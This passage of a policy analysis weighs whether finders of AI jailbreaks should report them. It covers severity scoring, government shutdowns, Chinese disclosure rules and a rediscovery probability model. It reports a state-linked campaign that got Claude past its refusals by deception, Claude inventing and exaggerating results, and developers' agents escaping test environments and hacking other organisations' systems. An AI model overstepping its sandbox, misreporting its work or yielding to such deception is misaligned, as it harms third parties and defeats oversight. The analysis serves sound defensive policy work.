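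- Universality: how many kinds of request the jailbreak unblocks. Amazon's technique found several software flaws but isn't known to have worked in any other field, so it would score low or in the middle.
- Depth: whether it works for one question, a longer conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. Public accounts don't settle this.
- Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting help is, compared with what people can already get. On the evidence in the report this was low, because weaker models gave the same help.
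- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. At first, only Amazon's team and the people it told could do so, but the number grew after Moussouris described the method in public.

None of the four criteria in the industry's draft severity scale corresponds to depth. Depth matters because a jailbreak that works for only one question has limited use in a long cyberattack. Unlike the industry draft, the CNAS axes also apply to misuse other than cyberattacks.

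The government would then match its response to the score. From mildest to most severe, the responses would be to fix the particular jailbreak, change the safeguards more broadly, limit access to people with a verified identity, and cut off access completely. Many of Fable 5's users might have kept access in June if Anthropic had been able to verify their identities. Officials could also help likely victims, for example by securing the systems that attackers would target.

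Given these scores, officials would probably have asked for a fix in June. Under such a process, the chance of a ban would depend on the jailbreak. Someone could estimate that chance as near zero for a narrow finding, but not for a universal jailbreak.

CNAS's proposal doesn't specify which scores justify which response, or how quickly the reviewers must finish. The review would be advisory, so officials could still order a shutdown over a low-scoring jailbreak. The proposal also offers the finder no legal protection. The reviewers would decide whether to authorise public disclosure, which some finders would see as censorship, and the NSA, one of the two reviewing agencies, might not be neutral. An independent reviewer, or at least a published account of each decision, would address that last problem.

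### Why officials may need to act on a report

A government that had promised never to act on jailbreak reports could not protect the public from a serious jailbreak. Suppose a finder shows that anyone can get a model to design a pathogen or break into hospital networks, and the developer needs two weeks to fix it. Officials bound by that promise could not have the model switched off in the meantime, even though a shutdown is reversible and an attacker who gets a weapon design has it permanently.

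The government's position in June looks stronger given that officials couldn't yet know how little the technique gave attackers. If it had given them the full abilities of Mythos, a cautious two-week review would have been a serious mistake.

A promise to ignore reports might not be believable. After a disaster, the public would not accept that officials had known about the jailbreak and done nothing because of an agreement. Finders probably understand this, so they may not trust the promise in the cases that matter most. Both existing systems make exceptions for similar reasons. ASRS excludes accidents and crimes, and the 2015 Act lets officials respond to specific threats of serious harm.

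But the argument gives much less support to acting before anyone knows how serious a report is than to acting on reports known to be serious. Every unnecessary shutdown also makes people less willing to report the next jailbreak to the government. Whether officials should move quickly depends on how long a check would take and what an attacker could do in the meantime. If testers can try the technique on other models in a day or two, waiting that long seems reasonable unless someone is already using it for attacks. Officials could ask the developer to limit the most dangerous functions during the check.

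A workable rule would therefore let the government restrict a model only after reproducing the jailbreak, confirming that the jailbreak gave attackers something new and allowing the developer a short time to respond. Officials could skip these steps in an emergency, but would have to explain why afterwards. The rule would mostly protect people with findings like Amazon's. Finders would still have some reason to fear a ban, because a dangerous jailbreak could cause one.

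### Investigations after companies' own disclosures

Developers have to make a similar choice about their own incidents. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own AI agents acting outside instructions, often during tests. Some of the agents got into other organisations' systems. These were not jailbreak reports, because nobody had tricked the models past their safeguards.

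In October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. The probe began in the summer, so Anthropic's main account of the incidents, published on October 9, can't have started it, but anything a company publishes during an investigation can become evidence.

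The European case is more directly connected to the disclosures. On December 4, Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the European Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, starting as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Since August, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

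A company that watches this may publish less, or investigate its own incidents less thoroughly so that it has less to publish, much as a finder may keep a jailbreak secret. But companies are less free to stay silent, because the owner of a hacked system may notice and go to the authorities first. A regulator that learned of an incident that way would have reason to be harsher on the company than if the company had reported it.

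Regulators also have a good reason to ask questions when a company admits that its software broke into someone else's computers. They could investigate and still reduce the penalty for a company that reported promptly. It's not yet clear how the Commission would treat such a company, or whether it has jurisdiction over all the incidents. Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover the companies' testing because of an exemption for research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, developers would have less to fear in Europe from disclosing what an agent did in a test than what it did while a customer was using it.

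## Foreign actors who find the same jailbreaks

According to CyberScoop, the officials who restricted Fable 5 in June reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. The same reasoning is an argument against silence, because a finder who says nothing for fear of a ban leaves the jailbreak working for anyone else who finds it, including foreign intelligence services and criminal groups. This argument's strength depends largely on whether a report leads to a lasting fix and whether attackers could get the same help from another model.

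### Why silence may favour attackers

The argument runs as follows.

1. Someone who wants a model to stay available finds a jailbreak and tells nobody.
2. The developer doesn't know about the jailbreak, so it keeps working.
3. Other people look for jailbreaks too, and sooner or later one of them may find the same one. This is called rediscovery.
4. A friendly finder might report it. A foreign service or a criminal group would rather keep it, because a report would end its usefulness.
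5. Fear of a ban therefore reduces the number of friendly reports and has no effect on hostile finders, who were never going to report anything.

The fourth step has exceptions, because criminals sometimes report a flaw for money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker linked to the ShinyHunters extortion gang who had broken into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them.

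No public case appears to show one person keeping an AI jailbreak secret and a foreign group later using the same one. Such a case would be hard to recognise, since neither party would have much reason to talk about it. The available evidence concerns these steps separately.

### Documented misuse of American models

The clearest case of a foreign state using a jailbroken American model is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

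Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack, and a human operator reviewed the result in two to ten minutes. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, and the operators used deception to get past that training, so this was a jailbreak in the sense used here.

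Anthropic's account mentions no outside report of the jailbreak. The company noticed the campaign because it went on for so long. It spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent, closing accounts as it identified them and alerting affected organisations and the authorities. The attackers also had trouble with Claude, which exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance reporting stolen passwords that didn't work. Anthropic is the only source for the attribution and for Claude's share of the work.

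The company's September 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026. One Russian-speaking operation, which Anthropic linked to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations, and one of its automated projects found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.

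Anthropic doesn't mention a jailbreak in its descriptions of these two groups. The groups may not have needed one for much of the work, since models do ordinary security tasks for anyone who asks. The cases are good evidence that foreign attackers want American models, but they don't show that unreported jailbreaks gave the attackers access.

Other reports describe jailbreaking more directly, though in less detail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks for hacking. They also cite reports that Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning. Some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

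### China's rules on reporting software flaws

The Chinese government can learn of flaws in ordinary software without its own people rediscovering them, because rules that took effect on September 1, 2021 direct many reports to the state. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules as part of current Chinese law, and *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) summarises what they require.

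- A company that learns of a flaw in its own hardware or software must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. If it refuses to correct a breach of this duty, or the breach has severe consequences, the fine is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.
- The rules encourage other people to tell the product's maker and the government's databases, but don't require it.
- People who look for flaws generally may not publish one before the maker has fixed it. A finder who thinks early publication is necessary has to assess the matter with the maker and report to two ministries, which then decide.
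- They may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

Much of this resembles coordinated disclosure, except that the government learns of the flaw while it can still be exploited. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traced where the reports go. The ministry passes them to China's national response team, which shares data with partner organisations, including the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

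That intelligence service also runs its own database. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership requirements that its 151 member companies must together supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. These figures are not a count of actual submissions. The researchers believe the service almost certainly considers the flaws for use in attacks. Microsoft reported that hacking groups based in China used more previously unknown flaws after the rules began, and considered the rules a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data.

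The best-known test of the rules involved Log4Shell, the flaw that Anthropic's draft severity scale uses as an example. On November 24, 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported it to Apache, which maintains the affected software, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. Apache released a patch on December 6. SecurityWeek reported that criminals and state-sponsored groups exploited the flaw, probably starting before the patch came out.

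Chen had followed coordinated disclosure practice, but the ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the Chinese authorities first. Alibaba Cloud said it had not initially realised how severe the flaw was, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

Commentators disagree about whether Alibaba broke the rules. Duan and Xie, like the South China Morning Post, apply the two-day duty only to a company's own products, and this software belonged to Apache. Cary and Del Rosso think the duty also covers products that a company uses, partly because of what happened to Alibaba. The suspension is weak evidence for their reading, since the ministry withdrew from a partnership instead of imposing one of the fines in the rules. But other Chinese companies could see that they might lose the government's goodwill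 if they told a foreign software maker first.

### Whether China's rules cover jailbreaks

The 2021 rules refer to "network products" and don't specifically mention AI models, at least in these summaries. Officials may now count AI products, since a Chinese research academy launched a database of flaws in them in December 2025 under the ministry's guidance, according to an item on the investment site Webull. It is unclear from the item whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw.

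Suppose a researcher at a Chinese company finds a jailbreak of Claude. Even if the rules cover jailbreaks, the two-day duty would fall on Anthropic as the maker, and it probably wouldn't bind an American company with no business in China. The researcher could legally tell Anthropic, but the rules as worded would bar them from sending unpublished details to CERT/CC, UK AISI or a fellow researcher abroad. Because of what happened to Alibaba, their employer might also insist on telling the ministry first.

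The rules probably don't compel anyone to hand over jailbreaks of foreign models. But they limit which foreign recipients a well-meaning Chinese finder can report to, and the government has a channel for receiving reports. A third-party clearinghouse like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would have trouble getting reports from China, because it would be a foreign recipient that didn't make the product.

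### How much a report could reduce the risk

A simple model shows what a report might achieve. Let h be the monthly rate at which hostile finders, taken together, discover a particular jailbreak, and f the rate for friendly finders who would report it. If the original finder says nothing, the chance that a hostile finder comes first is

h / (h + f).

If both rates are 2% a month, this chance is one half. If the original finder reports the jailbreak and the developer fixes it in half a month, hostile finders have about a 1% chance of finding it before the fix. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for jailbreaks.

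A reasonable guess is that a fix takes half a month. Cary and Del Rosso cite nine days between report and patch for software flaws in 2018 and 2019, and Anthropic had a fix for the Amazon technique within 18 days of the export controls. If hostile actors have a 2% chance per month of finding the same jailbreak, their chance of finding it before the fix is 0.6% over nine days and 1.2% over 18 days.

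The 50% figure overstates the danger of silence because it allows unlimited time. At these rates, there is only a 38% chance that anyone finds the jailbreak within a year, and so a 19% chance that a hostile finder does so first. The table gives the results for other rates.

| Hostile rate per month | Friendly rate per month | Hostile finder first, no time limit | Hostile finder first, within a year | Hostile finder before a fix, if reported |
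|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 50% | 19% | 1% |
| 2% | 1% | 67% | 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 2% | 83% | 64% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 20% | 5% | 0.2% |

In the second row, fear of a ban also silences half of the other friendly finders, and hostile finders come first two-thirds of the time. But the one-year figure hardly changes, because at such low rates most jailbreaks remain undiscovered after a year. The hostile rate matters much more, and it is the rate outsiders know least about.

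A rediscovery rate of 2% a month comes to about 21% a year. Measured rates for software flaws would be an imperfect check on this figure. They tend to be too low, because researchers can count a rediscovery when two people report the same flaw but miss hostile finders who keep it secret. Jailbreaks may also be easier to rediscover than software flaws, since anyone with an account can try prompts and many people start from the same public techniques.

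These results fit into the decision model for Pliny's case. With its values, reporting to the government is worthwhile only if the fix is worth more than 12.4 to the finder: 1 for the trouble of reporting, plus a 5.7% chance of a ban that the finder counts as a loss of 200. In the first row of the table, a report cuts the yearly chance of hostile discovery by 18 percentage points. If that is the only benefit the finder cares about, reporting is worthwhile when the harm an attacker would do is at least 69, or about a third as bad as an unnecessary ban. Many finders would probably put the harm from a serious universal jailbreak above that.

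### Whether the fix makes a difference

The model assumes that the fix works and that the attacker has no other jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. But they also mention research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading AI models tested.

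Suppose a model has 100 jailbreaks, and hostile actors have a 2% chance each month of finding any given one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding at least one in half a month is 63%. If the developer fixes one jailbreak, that chance is still 63% to the nearest percentage point. In this case, reporting a single jailbreak does almost nothing to protect against a foreign service, which could still find one of the other 99.

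Many real jailbreaks exploit the same weakness, so one report may let the developer train a classifier that blocks dozens of them. Such a report is worth far more than the example suggests, but the finder can't easily tell in advance whether a report will have this effect.

The case against silence is therefore strongest for the best-protected models. If working jailbreaks are rare and take skilled people weeks to find, closing one may leave an attacker without any. If anyone can jailbreak a model for a few hundred dollars, the developer needs to improve the model's safeguards as a whole, and it matters little whether one finder keeps quiet. A finder could still help by telling the developer, or the public in general terms, how easy the model was to break.

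### What attackers can get without a jailbreak

A jailbreak also does little for an attacker who can get the same help from a model without safeguards. According to Anthropic's own comparison, this was true of the Amazon finding. Open-weight models are the obvious substitute, because an attacker can download them, remove the safeguards and use them without a company watching. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), was available for download in October.

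How much a jailbreak adds therefore depends on how far such models lag behind the best American ones. In *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, a June essay in Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier advised assuming that other leading models were no more than a few months behind Fable 5 and open models less than a year behind. He added that part of a model's hacking ability comes from the harness, the ordinary software that connects it to tools and directs its work. A company in Prague had reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable cybersecurity results with a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness. Schneier's gaps are an expert's working assumptions, but they are close to what the signatories of the June open letter wrote about Chinese models.

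The behaviour of attackers and Chinese companies suggests that the gap was still valuable in 2026. Criminals steal and resell API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Its stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, which it failed to do. Stolen keys also provide free computing and hide the thief behind the owner's name, but those advantages don't explain why anyone would want an unreleased model in particular.

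Chinese developers also rely on American models. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's accusation that seven Chinese labs had been distilling Claude, or training their own models on its answers. The largest operation, by people affiliated with Alibaba, peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. If this is right, those companies presumably thought Claude's answers were better than their own models' answers. Distillation also helps close the gap between their models and Claude, so their use of Claude in early 2026 may be weak evidence of how the models will compare at the end of the year.

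The calculation depends heavily on how soon a freely available model can do the same work. If that takes three months, a secret jailbreak is useful to an attacker for only three months. With both rates at 2%, hostile actors have a 5.7% chance of finding it first in that time, and a report reduces this by less than five percentage points. Reporting would then be worthwhile only if the expected harm from an attacker exceeded 260, which is worse than the ban the finder fears.

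But developers keep releasing stronger models, and 0DIN found that old techniques often still work on new ones, so an unreported jailbreak can regain its value with each release. Each subject also needs its own comparison. Anthropic tested other models only on the software flaws in Amazon's report, which doesn't show whether an open-weight model would give equally good help with a biological weapon.

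China may restrict the substitutes. In October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would ban the generation of malicious code and restrict tools for finding flaws. If the final rules applied to open-weight models, future releases might be less useful to attackers outside China, but China could not recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

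### Whether developers catch misuse without a report

Someone inclined to keep quiet may also expect the developer to notice any serious misuse. Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign without help from a finder. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, which is hard to hide. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic also banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity, and it identified them through automated safeguards and its own investigators.

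Monitoring for misuse is only a partial substitute for a report of the jailbreak. By the time Anthropic worked out what was happening in the 2025 espionage campaign, the group behind it had already broken into several organisations. In 2026, a politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign using only stolen API keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. The number of banned accounts doesn't show how many others went unnoticed, and banning an account doesn't stop other people from using the same jailbreak unless the developer also studies how it was done. Anthropic did improve its classifiers after the espionage campaign.

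Monitoring probably helps least where the harm would be greatest. A large hacking campaign needs many requests, but someone who wants a few missing steps for a chemical or biological weapon might need only a short conversation, which would give the developer far less to notice.

Monitoring also varies between companies. Anthropic's reports describe only Claude, and someone who finds a jailbreak in a less careful developer's model has less reason to assume that anyone is monitoring its use. But such a developer may also be less likely to act on a report of the jailbreak.

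### Publication and model bans

The argument against staying silent supports reporting a jailbreak privately rather than publishing it. Publication gives the technique to all hostile actors at once. In the example, their chance of having it before the fix would rise from 1% to nearly 100%. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals who rush to exploit patched software flaws before users install the patch. A fix to a hosted model reaches every user at once, but a published technique may still work on other companies' models. Private reporting is safer, though the Amazon method still became public within days.

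A ban has a security benefit because it takes the model away from everyone, including attackers. This disables every jailbreak of that model, including those that only a foreign service knows about. In the example with 100 jailbreaks, fixing one made no difference, and only switching the model off would help. This is a serious argument for the government's approach when a model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

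Restricting only foreign users would achieve less than switching a model off for everyone. The day before Fable 5 came out, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about relay services, grey-market platforms that give Chinese users access to foreign models. Jiang (2026) reports in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that the ministry was worried about privacy breaches and illicit trading in data. An American order that only barred foreign nationals would have led such services to look for ways round it. Because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, the relays lost Fable 5 too.

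Katie Moussouris wrote for Luta Security that the shutdown inconvenienced Chinese developers but didn't slow them down, because they kept working with GPT-5.5 and other capable models. She gave no figures, but the government had left those American models available, so attackers could have used them too.

Schneier thought a ban could at best delay the problem briefly, and that the delay would be useful only if people used it. The most obvious use is to repair software before attackers get equally strong models, and defenders can do that faster with the model. A ban that also applies to defenders therefore loses some of the benefit of the delay. The government partly addressed this by restoring Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations before it let Fable 5 return.
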